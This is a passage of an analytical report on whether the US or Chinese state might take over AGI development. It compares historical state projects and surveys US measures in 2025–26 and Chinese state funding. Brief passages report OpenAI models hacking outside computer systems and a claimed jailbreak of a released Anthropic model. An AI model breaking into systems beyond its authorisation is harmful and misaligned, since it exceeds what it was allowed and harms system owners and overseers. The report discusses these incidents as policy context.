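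Companies may make it easier for a government project to start without a crisis. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security holes. The Cairo Review argues that a company that restricts a release in this way has already accepted the main premise of state control, which is that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

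Operational integration between the state and AI laboratories depends more on budgets than on legal powers. Defence and intelligence agencies pay for classified versions of models and secure facilities to run them. Officials may also give favoured laboratories priority for chips and electricity. In return, the state gets reliable access to the best models and more influence over what the laboratories work on. The result would resemble the defence industry, in which private companies depend on public money and serve the government first in an emergency.

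Soft nationalisation can become a state project at this point without any change of ownership, but the government would have to pay for much more of the work than it does now. Anthropic spends about 400 times as much a year on compute alone as the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with the company was worth. A customer that small can make demands but can't decide what the company researches.

Ownership would let the state appoint managers and keep the profits, but it would be expensive and legally difficult. Buying all of Anthropic at its first-day price would cost $1.75 trillion, or almost twelve years of spending at Apollo's scale. The government could not requisition the company under the Defense Production Act, because Congress let that power expire in 1953 (Press 2026, *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*). Taking over a laboratory would also raise disputes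 about compensation, intellectual property and contracts with cloud providers.

The Cairo Review lists four developments that could lead to integration or something stronger: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major advance that regulators discover too late, military dependence on frontier AI, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Military dependence is the most likely of the four to develop without a crisis, because it can grow one contract at a time.

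### Four American projects

The US government has started several large research projects, some after a shock and others without one. The Manhattan Project was a mixed case.

In October 1939, a few weeks after Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt approved research on uranium. He believed that the United States could not risk letting Hitler alone have "extremely powerful bombs", according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010*. Little happened until July 1941, when a British group code-named the MAUD Committee sent a draft report to Vannevar Bush, who was in charge of American war research. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion, and that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years. The committee's report was influential because it contained production plans drawn up by scientists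 whom Roosevelt and his advisers trusted, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*.

On 9 October 1941, Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without further permission. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor two months later. Roosevelt tentatively approved building the bomb on 19 January 1942. By that spring, the project had gone from "too little money and no deadlines" to plenty of money and too little time, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

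Roosevelt approved full-scale plants in December 1942. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* calls this decision almost inevitable after the earlier ones, and concludes that "no single decision created the American atomic bomb project". Low early cost estimates probably helped the project get started. In November 1941, a scientific committee estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million, while the whole project ended up costing $2.2 billion.

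The Manhattan Project began gradually, but under pressure. Roosevelt approved the research before the United States entered the war, but fighting had already begun in Europe and he feared a German bomb. Most of the money came after Pearl Harbor.

NASA was also planning Apollo before the event that made it possible. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and Congress created NASA the following year. By October 1960, NASA had named its Moon project and hired three aerospace companies to study it. But "the decisive stimulus was still lacking", according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. That stimulus came on 12 April 1961, when Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space.

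Even then, President Kennedy put off the decision when the head of NASA told him, two days after Gagarin's flight, that a Moon landing would cost more than $20 billion, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA’s Priorities*. Within days, the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba added to the pressure. On 25 May, Kennedy asked Congress for an extra $531 million for the coming year and an estimated $7 billion to $9 billion over the following five (the speech is in NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*).

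In 1983, after a much milder scare, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started Strategic Computing, a programme to develop intelligent machines. Japan had begun its own programme the year before, and a book about it worried many people in Congress, according to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*. But they mainly feared that an ally would take the lead in an important industry. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, still had to win support for the programme. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes his success largely to his willingness to promise specific applications, including a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots.

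The programme ran until 1993 and cost about $100 million a year, according to *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), which describes its aim as what people would now call AGI. It produced useful research but fell far short of that aim. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the programme's history, suggests that many of its goals were premature. Even people who had worked on the programme disagreed about its goals, according to interviews conducted for *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002).

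The Human Genome Project is the clearest example of a government project that started without a crisis. The Department of Energy already studied how radiation damages genes, and in 1986 one of its research directors, Charles DeLisi, proposed reading all human DNA. The department spent about $5 million on pilot projects. Congress began to fund the work soon afterwards, and the project formally started in October 1990 with a plan to spend $3 billion over 15 years. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that his private company would do the job in three years. This competition led the public project to move its deadline from 2005 to 2003, and it finished that year.

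| Project | Decisive step | Did a shock start it? | Average yearly cost (2008 dollars) | Result | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | Approval of full-scale plants, December 1942 | Partly | $4 billion | Bomb within three years of that approval | Secret even from most of Congress |
| Apollo | Kennedy's request to Congress, May 1961 | Yes | $7 billion | Moon landing after eight years | Mostly public |
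| Strategic Computing | DARPA's plan, 1983 | No, apart from worry about Japan | About $0.2 billion | Ended after ten years without its main goal | Mostly public |
| Human Genome | Formal start, October 1990 | No | About $0.3 billion | Finished after 13 years | Public, with new data released within a day from 1996 |

The costs of the Manhattan Project and Apollo come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The other two are Levin and Maas's figures, adjusted for inflation.

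The US government spent over ten times as much a year on the Manhattan Project and Apollo as on the two projects that began without a shock. The Manhattan Project and Apollo also moved faster, although four cases are too few to tell how much of that was due to the shock. The Human Genome Project might not have gone much faster with ten times the money, because it depended on better sequencing machines.

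War seems to matter more than a sudden shock in keeping a government project secret. Kennedy announced Apollo publicly, whereas congressional leaders gave the Manhattan Project effectively unlimited funding in February 1944 while knowing almost nothing about it. In peacetime, a president who wanted tens of billions of dollars a year for AGI would probably have to explain why to many more people.

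Some expensive projects begin without a crisis. The Pentagon started planning the F-35 fighter in the 1990s, and Levin and Maas put its cost to the United States at around $16 billion a year over 60 years. The military was already used to buying fighters, so it didn't need a crisis to justify another one. If AGI became an ordinary military requirement, a government might fund it in the same way. But $16 billion is only about a third of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

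### When AGI looks like an engineering problem

The MAUD report changed American policy although it described no accident or attack. It showed that building an atomic bomb was mainly a matter of engineering. Levin and Maas argue that governments could change their minds about AGI for the same reason. They call the period when this is possible a "runway", when researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and understand the remaining problems well enough to solve them within a few years if given a very large budget.

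Before that point, extra money does much less. Levin and Maas point out that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. They say such a problem has a small "surface area", meaning that few people can usefully work on it at once.

Once a government believes it is on the runway, it has two reasons to start a "sprint". It could get AGI quickly, and a rival that has reached the same conclusion might get there first. Fear of each other could lead both sides to start even if neither had wanted AGI for aggressive purposes. Levin and Maas imagined a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, which they put at about $80 billion a year in 2020.

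They suggest six signs that the runway is near:

- researchers have divided AGI into well-defined smaller problems
- they can predict how much progress a given amount of compute or data will buy
- progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent
- several promising approaches can go ahead at the same time
- experiments give results quickly
- laboratories or governments suddenly change how they spend money

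In 2020, Levin and Maas thought the runway was probably still in the future, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. That evidence now points the other way, because total capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year. This is over ten times the cost of the sprint they imagined, which they had expected to be beyond private companies.

The US government has not responded with a sprint of its own, perhaps because companies are already sprinting with investors' money. The theory may therefore be more useful for predicting what would happen if the companies stopped. If officials still believed that a few years of heavy spending would produce AGI, they could no longer rely on companies to do the spending.

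Governments could also start a sprint too early. Levin and Maas think DARPA made this mistake with Strategic Computing. They argue that sprints would still matter even if nine out of ten were premature, because the tenth would produce AGI. But governments might be slow to fund another attempt after an expensive failure.

### The forecast of a project by 2028

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state project. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecasts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects scientists, executives and officials to agree gradually that AGI is close, and then something frightening to happen, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading laboratories. He predicts that Congress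 will provide trillions of dollars, the laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner compares this to the Covid-19 pandemic. In early March 2020, few American officials took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending of over 10% of GDP. He expects the government to be late and clumsy at first, as it was with the atomic bomb, when the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to receive only $6,000 for his early research.

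He also thinks a government project is necessary, because he believes no private company can protect AGI from Chinese intelligence and no chief executive should command so much military power. He fears that competing companies would be unable to slow down when safety required it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, so official advisers have proposed one without waiting for a disaster.

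The main argument against the forecast is that governments seldom take over technologies just because armies need them. Electricity, steel and computing are essential in war, but private companies supply most of them. The United States protects the secrets of a stealth bomber without controlling every power station and steelworks that contributes to it. If AGI is a general resource like electricity, nuclear weapons would be a misleading precedent, because the government could buy AGI from companies and keep only its military applications secret.

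The comparison with electricity is weaker if a thief can use a stolen AGI immediately. A spy who steals the design of a power station still has to build it, but running an AGI from copied weights takes only enough chips. The government would then have a strong reason to protect the laboratories, but it could do so through security rules and contracts without merging them.

A takeover could also damage what the government wanted to acquire. jhallard's blog post *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* raises the problem of tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that can't be fully written down. A laboratory depends on researchers who have this skill, and they can resign. AI researchers might feel less loyalty to a project begun in peacetime than physicists felt to the Manhattan Project, when they had a war to win.

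Others object to government control on principle. Adam Thierer argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control or state ownership. If he is right, today's calls are weak evidence that the government will act on them.

Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree less than it may seem. He doesn't insist on government ownership, and suggests that the laboratories could work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, which would be an extensive form of soft nationalisation. They still disagree, mostly about whether the companies would merge into one project, and how soon. In December 2026 the leading laboratories are still separate private companies, so his forecast now requires a very rapid change. Such changes do happen, as his account of Covid-19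 illustrates, but usually after a shock.

### If companies had already stopped

These forecasts assume that private AI development is going well. If companies lost their reason to build AGI, the government might have to build it or do without. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that if frontier systems cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, only large technology companies, national governments or a US-led alliance could afford to build them. If the companies were deterred, that would leave only governments, acting alone or in the alliance.

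The US government has stepped in before when private companies could not or would not provide something it wanted. Congress created the passenger railway Amtrak in 1970, when most private passenger lines were close to bankruptcy (Harrell, 2025, *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*). The Panama Canal, which NASA considers the only peacetime project comparable to Apollo, is an even closer precedent. A French company went bankrupt trying to build it, and the US government bought what was left of the project and finished it.

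A takeover would also be easier if the companies were in trouble. If Anthropic's value fell by 95%, the company would cost about $90 billion, which is less than one year of spending on Apollo's scale. Its researchers might welcome an offer from the government, and there would be spare chips to buy. The government might also find it easier to use the Defense Production Act to pay for new industrial capacity. Press explains that the president must first certify that American industry can't reasonably be expected to provide the capacity in time. That is hard to argue during a boom, but much easier after companies have given up.

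However, the government might not notice it was missing anything. The military could keep using the models it already had, and no company would be demonstrating better ones. Officials would have no new training runs to inspect or approve, so the early stages of soft nationalisation would have little purpose. Most of the events that Aschenbrenner expects to alarm Washington would also be less likely, because they result from rapid private progress. Even the Human Genome Project sped up only when a private company threatened to finish first.

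Whether a state project looks worthwhile depends on how much officials think AGI would benefit the country and how likely they think the project is to succeed. In the earlier example, AGI is worth $5 trillion and costs $100 billion to attempt. If officials count the whole value as a benefit to the country, the project is worth trying as long as its chance of success is above 2%. At 10%, the expected gain is $400 billion. But if officials take the companies' withdrawal as a sign that AGI is out of reach, and lower the chance to 1%, the expected loss is $50 billion.

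The reason for the withdrawal therefore matters a great deal.

| Why companies stopped | What officials might conclude | Likely effect on a state project |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would copy AGI and take the profit | The country would still benefit from AGI | Encourages it |
| Models stopped improving | AGI may not be achievable yet | Discourages it |
| Companies feared liability | AGI is dangerous, but the state can limit claims against itself and its contractors | Depends on how much officials fear an accident |
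| The law banned private development | AGI is too dangerous, or too dangerous for companies | Depends on whether the ban also applies to the state |
| Companies feared seizure | Investors don't trust the government | Encourages it, if the state still wants AGI |

A ban on private development might be part of a state project. Barnett and Scher expect a successful national project to prevent unauthorised development by absorbing friendly projects and blocking hostile ones. The state might also be able to do this without passing a ban, by buying or reserving so much of the available compute that nobody else could train a frontier model.

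What a government did would also depend on when companies stopped. If AGI still seemed decades away, a state project might resemble Strategic Computing, with a modest budget and a few military applications to justify it. If AGI seemed only a year or two away, officials would have recent evidence that it was possible, and agencies that already relied on frontier models would want better ones, so the government might well pay to finish the work without any further shock. If AGI seemed further off, the government would probably need a new reason for alarm before paying for that, and with private laboratories idle, the reason might have to come from abroad.

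## The United States in 2025 and 2026: more state control, privately owned labs

The US government has already taken several steps along the gradual route while private laboratories were thriving. Officials now see some models before release and put stricter terms into military contracts, and they have restricted access to at least one finished model. The government still has no laboratory that could build AGI.

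### Two projects compared to the atomic bomb

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put AGI at the top of its annual recommendations. It asked Congress to establish a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Under the proposal, Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act.

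Neither measure would have created a government laboratory. Despite the name, the commission wanted to pay private companies, much as NASA did for Apollo. The commission did not say how much the programme should cost, and Congress has not created it.

The Trump administration agreed that the United States was in a race with China but thought companies would win it if the government left them alone. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the administration's July 2025 AI plan as a hands-off policy towards commercial AI.

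On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. Its purpose is narrower than building AGI. The government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, presents it as a way to speed up scientific discovery. The order required the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform, and to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem within 270 days.

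The order itself provided no new money. In December 2025 the department announced a little over $320 million for the mission. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about that much every three days on computing and infrastructure.

Genesis comes closer than any other step so far to giving the state an AI laboratory, because the government owns the national laboratories and their scientists train AI models. But those models are mostly for research in fields such as physics and materials, and the mission relies on private partners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 organisations that signed agreements to take part. Nvidia and Oracle are supplying Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, with a machine called Solstice, which is planned to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Those chips would provide roughly as much computing power as 250,000 H100s, or about 15% of what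 OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

### Thirty days of early access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding security holes for general release. Within weeks the White House had drafted an order on testing such models and, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, invited AI executives to the signing. Trump rejected the draft on 21 May, hours before the planned signing, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. The draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a model before its release, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows them up to 30 days.

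The order put the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, in charge of a secret test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework by 1 August, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access to it, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it next. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

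Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), notes that the order explicitly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence. The order also funded no AI development. It told agencies to look for existing grants that could pay for finding security flaws. It also told them to hire more cybersecurity specialists, so the state gained staff who can judge a frontier model but none whose job is to build one.

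Early access may not stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray expects that if most of the industry joins the scheme, it could become the standard by which others judge a company, so refusing might hurt a company's reputation. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives already believe officials expect early access and regular consultation before a major launch. The test is also secret, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify.

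### Contracts and shares

Three days later, on 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum on how the military and intelligence agencies should use AI. According to an account by Fudan University in Shanghai, it gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures and told them to bring in models from several suppliers quickly. The memorandum's main requirement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, is that no company should be able to disable or materially change an AI system in use without the government's approval. The government would enforce this through contractual penalties and, if necessary, by ending the contract.

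The Council connects this demand to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum strengthens the government's position as a customer, but it doesn't put officials in charge of a supplier's research. Buying from several companies reduces the government's need to control any one of them.

The same week, the news outlet NOTUS reported that officials were considering government stakes in leading AI companies. Trump confirmed the talks on 5 June and described the public becoming "a partner with the companies". Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that White House officials had discussed the idea with OpenAI's Sam Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which might pay dividends to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a much larger stake of 50%, and Trump said their views on economics "aren't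 that far apart".

Trump's claim that he was talking to the major AI companies about a partnership surprised some of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*.

The government has taken shares in technology companies before, including the chipmaker Intel. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum computing companies $2 billion in return for shares, including a reported stake of about 1% in GlobalFoundries. Stakes of this size bring in some profit but little influence. Even a 50% stake would give the state control only if the shares carried enough votes. If a fund built to pay dividends held the shares, officials might also be less willing to slow the company down, because doing so could reduce its earnings.

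### The restriction on Fable 5

Soon after the June order, the government required a temporary restriction on access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a way to "jailbreak" the model, or get round its safeguards. The Cairo Review notes that the government gave no evidence or details. Amazon Web Services, one of Anthropic's cloud providers, had reportedly alerted officials to the problem. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify a broad restriction.

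This step went further than anything in the June order. Anthropic had judged the model ready for release, and the government overrode that judgement, at least for a while, only weeks after stating in the order that it claimed no power to license models. The Cairo Review calls the step perhaps the first real test of the new system. According to the article, cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision, and it remains unclear who had the authority to make it.

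The restriction is the best evidence that state control can grow without a new law, but it is a single case with disputed facts. It gave the government no money or researchers, and the power to delay a product is much weaker than the power to decide what the laboratory builds next. But if developers come to expect such delays, they may consult officials earlier, perhaps while still training a model.

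### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September, OpenAI's models had hacked outside computer systems, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier. On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) met Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page document as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far.

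The Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no legal penalties but mentions possible future laws or regulations. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as proof that companies were taking responsibility.

On the same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force, which he announced a few days later, is therefore a task force on AI in general, and its name doesn't mean the government is trying to build superintelligence.

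Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum describing Anthropic as a security risk, is a vice chair. He is now building the system through which AI companies will report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents to the government.

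The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until mid-February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports. But according to a White House account, the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

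In an agreement with the Force on 3 December, each of the six companies promised to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

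These promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Companies choose and pay their own auditors. If the companies keep their promises, the government will learn more about their safety work, but it will not have bought any chips or hired anyone to train a model.

### Was Mythos a wake-up event?

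The argument that Mythos was a wake-up event rests on how quickly policy changed afterwards. The Trump administration had been removing restrictions on AI developers for more than a year. Two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Trump signed an order that Ropes & Gray call the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. The order was about cyberattacks, and Anthropic had held Mythos back because of its ability to carry them out. The Cairo Review says that Mythos drove the change and was the main reason AI was on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May.

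Officials' actions are also consistent with this. Amodei held talks at the White House in April. By early June the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency to help.

But official explanations of the order don't settle whether Mythos caused it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, the protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI, all of which a government could have wanted without Mythos.

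Several of the other measures clearly have older roots:

- President Biden had required developers to report safety tests in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to voluntary government testing in 2024.
- Trump launched the Genesis Mission more than four months before Mythos.
- The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI, which led to the June memorandum's contract terms, dates from 2025.
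- Officials had been discussing a stake in OpenAI since at least mid-2025.

The Accord came almost six months after Mythos and followed actual security failures, which are probably a better explanation for it.

Mythos therefore seems to have been a wake-up event for cybersecurity, but not for AGI. Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing six weeks after Gagarin's flight. The Trump administration reacted to Mythos almost as fast, but it asked for early access to private companies' models. Mythos may even have weakened the argument for a state project, because it showed that a private company could produce something the NSA wanted and that the NSA could get it by asking.

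Later shocks also had limited effects. When AI companies made discoveries that affected cryptography, the government judged that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Even when models broke into outside systems, the response was a pledge by the companies to police themselves. A more destructive incident could still produce a much stronger reaction.

### How far control has gone

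The United States is well into the first stage of state control, visibility, although most of what officials see depends on companies agreeing to show it. It has tried the second stage, conditional permission, at least once, with Fable 5. No federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

The third stage, operational integration, has begun in defence and intelligence. Agencies run frontier models on classified systems and write tighter contracts for them. But the leading companies don't depend on this work. Anthropic lost most of its Pentagon business in 2026 and still had the largest initial public offering on record. For AI laboratories, the fourth stage, state ownership, is still only a proposal.

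A state project would need much more in every respect.

| | What the government has | What it would need to match one leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $320 million announced for Genesis in December 2025, plus contracts to use private models | $40 billion to $50 billion a year for compute alone |
| Compute | A planned machine of about 250,000 H100-equivalents, mainly for science | More than a million H100-equivalents, going by the end of 2025 |
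| Staff | National laboratory scientists, model testers and cybersecurity specialists | Probably several hundred frontier researchers, with engineers to support them |
| Authority | Contract terms, voluntary access and a disputed power to delay releases | The power to set research priorities and decide who may use the results |

Money is the clearest gap. A budget of $50 billion a year would be over 150 times the amount in the first Genesis announcement. An administration can rename a technology or form a task force by itself, but it can't sustain spending on that scale without a vote in Congress. The commission's 2024 proposal was therefore in one way more ambitious than anything that followed, because the commission asked for multiyear contracts and the money to pay for them.

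If Congress provided the money, the government could reserve chips from cloud companies and hire an existing laboratory to work towards goals that officials set. The government might then gain the authority to direct AGI development through a contract that a company willingly accepted.

### Functional nationalisation or ordinary government?

The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalisation is already happening, and that the United States is closer to functional nationalisation than to formal seizure. It argues that AI laboratories remain privately owned but increasingly operate like regulated strategic infrastructure, and that ownership matters less than who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The government can put pressure on a company through its contracts, its cloud providers and its need for chips and power, so even an officially voluntary request may be difficult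 to refuse. The Cairo Review also cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, as an early sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

Most of these measures can also be seen as ordinary procurement and light regulation. Every large customer wants a product that the supplier can't switch off, and governments inspect banks, aircraft and medicines far more strictly than they inspect AI. The June order begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" (White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). Basu sees the Accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation, which is almost the opposite of nationalisation. A later president could also easily abandon the voluntary measures.

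One way to decide between these views is to look at what a company can still refuse. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the government punished it but did not take over its research. Companies still choose what to train, how much to spend and whom to hire, so the ordinary-government view fits the evidence better on those decisions. The release of models with dangerous cyber abilities is different, because Anthropic apparently could not keep Fable 5 fully available against the government's wishes. If officials regularly delayed releases or shaped training plans, "functional nationalisation" would be a fair description of the industry as a whole.

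Both views assume that the companies want to keep building. The government influences them largely through things they want, such as permission to release a model, contracts and freedom from stricter laws. A company that had given up on AGI would have little reason to bargain.

The steps taken so far would nevertheless give a state project a better start than it would have had in 2024. The government now has staff who can test frontier models, working relationships with the laboratories, and a task force that includes senior administration officials. If private development stopped, the staff and the task force could tell the president how close the companies had come to AGI and which teams were worth hiring, but they would still have to persuade Congress to fund the project.

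## State-backed and state-owned programmes in rival countries

If China's leaders decided to spend $50 billion a year on AGI, no independent legislature could refuse them the money. China also has its own AI chip industry and several companies not far behind the leading American ones, so it is the country most likely to take over AGI development if those American companies stopped. Other governments have money and plans but depend much more on American suppliers.

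### Why a state might build AGI at a loss

A state can count benefits that a company cannot sell. Suppose a Chinese company has a 5% chance of building AGI, which would be worth $5 trillion, and could keep 10% of that value. Its expected income is $25 billion, so an attempt that costs $100 billion loses $75 billion on average. A government that counted the full $5 trillion as a gain for the country would expect to gain $150 billion after costs. If it also valued the military advantage at $2 trillion, its expected gain would be $250 billion.

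Governments also pay for prestige, and they can absorb losses that would ruin a company. In 1962 Britain and France expected to spend £150 million to £170 million on developing Concorde, their supersonic airliner. They spent more than £1 billion, and only 14 aircraft entered airline service.

A state can also limit lawsuits against itself, and where courts are not independent its victims may get nothing. But a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster is still an expected loss of $100 billion, whoever bears it. Counting that loss would reduce a government's $150 billion gain to $50 billion, but a government that ignored it, or expected foreigners to suffer most of it, would be much harder to deter.

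### What a government cannot simply order

Government money is not enough by itself to produce advanced chips. The Chinese city of Wuhan backed Hongxin, a chipmaker founded in 2017 that planned to spend 128 billion yuan, almost $20 billion, on a factory to make them. Hongxin ran out of money in 2020 and dismissed its staff the next year without having started production.

China has since become much better at making AI chips, but its output is still small. Huawei, the country's leading chip designer, will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). American export controls deny China the best manufacturing equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while the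 computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte rises from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

A government also can't make researchers work well for an employer they dislike, even if it can stop them from leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. Even DeepSeek, probably the most admired AI company in China, sought outside money partly to keep its staff, according to Global Neighbours' *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*.

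Fast progress also depends on running many experiments without equipment failures. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The training kept running into technical problems, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the finished model. Political pressure seems to have slowed DeepSeek's work. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

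### Who builds AI in China

The Chinese state is involved in almost every part of the industry, but in quite different ways.

| Kind of organisation | Examples | Who pays | Who decides what to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private laboratories | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, and parts of Alibaba and ByteDance | Founders, shareholders and customers, with growing help from state funds | Founders and managers, within the state's rules |
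| State-funded institutes | Beijing Academy of AI, Beijing Institute for General AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory | National and city governments | Directors who answer to those governments |
| State-owned firms | China Mobile, China Telecom | Customers, and the state as main shareholder | Managers whom the Communist Party appoints |
| State investors | The national AI fund, the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund | National and local governments and state firms | Fund managers who follow government priorities |

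Huawei is hard to place in the table. It says its employees own it through a trade union committee, but outsiders have long disputed what that ownership means in practice.

Private laboratories build China's most capable models. That was less clear in 2021, when the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI released Wu Dao 2.0, then the largest language model anyone had announced. But Tang Jie, who led the work, had also co-founded Zhipu AI, and companies like Zhipu soon took the lead. State-owned firms matter more as builders of data centres and, increasingly, as investors.

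State investors are much more important in China than in the United States. Across all industries, they supplied over 90% of the capital committed to China's private equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to Chen (2026), *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. For AI alone, the research firm Rhodium Group estimates that state funds and related bodies provide about a quarter of direct investment in 2026, according to a Chinese news summary of its findings, 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Rhodium puts their share in chips and servers at 47%, with banks, most of them state-owned, providing another 14%.

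The Chinese government can also steer companies in which it owns almost nothing. Since 2023, developers have had to register public AI models with regulators before launch. In 2021, a state-owned firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. In November 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling more than $34 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to start.

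### DeepSeek's new shareholders

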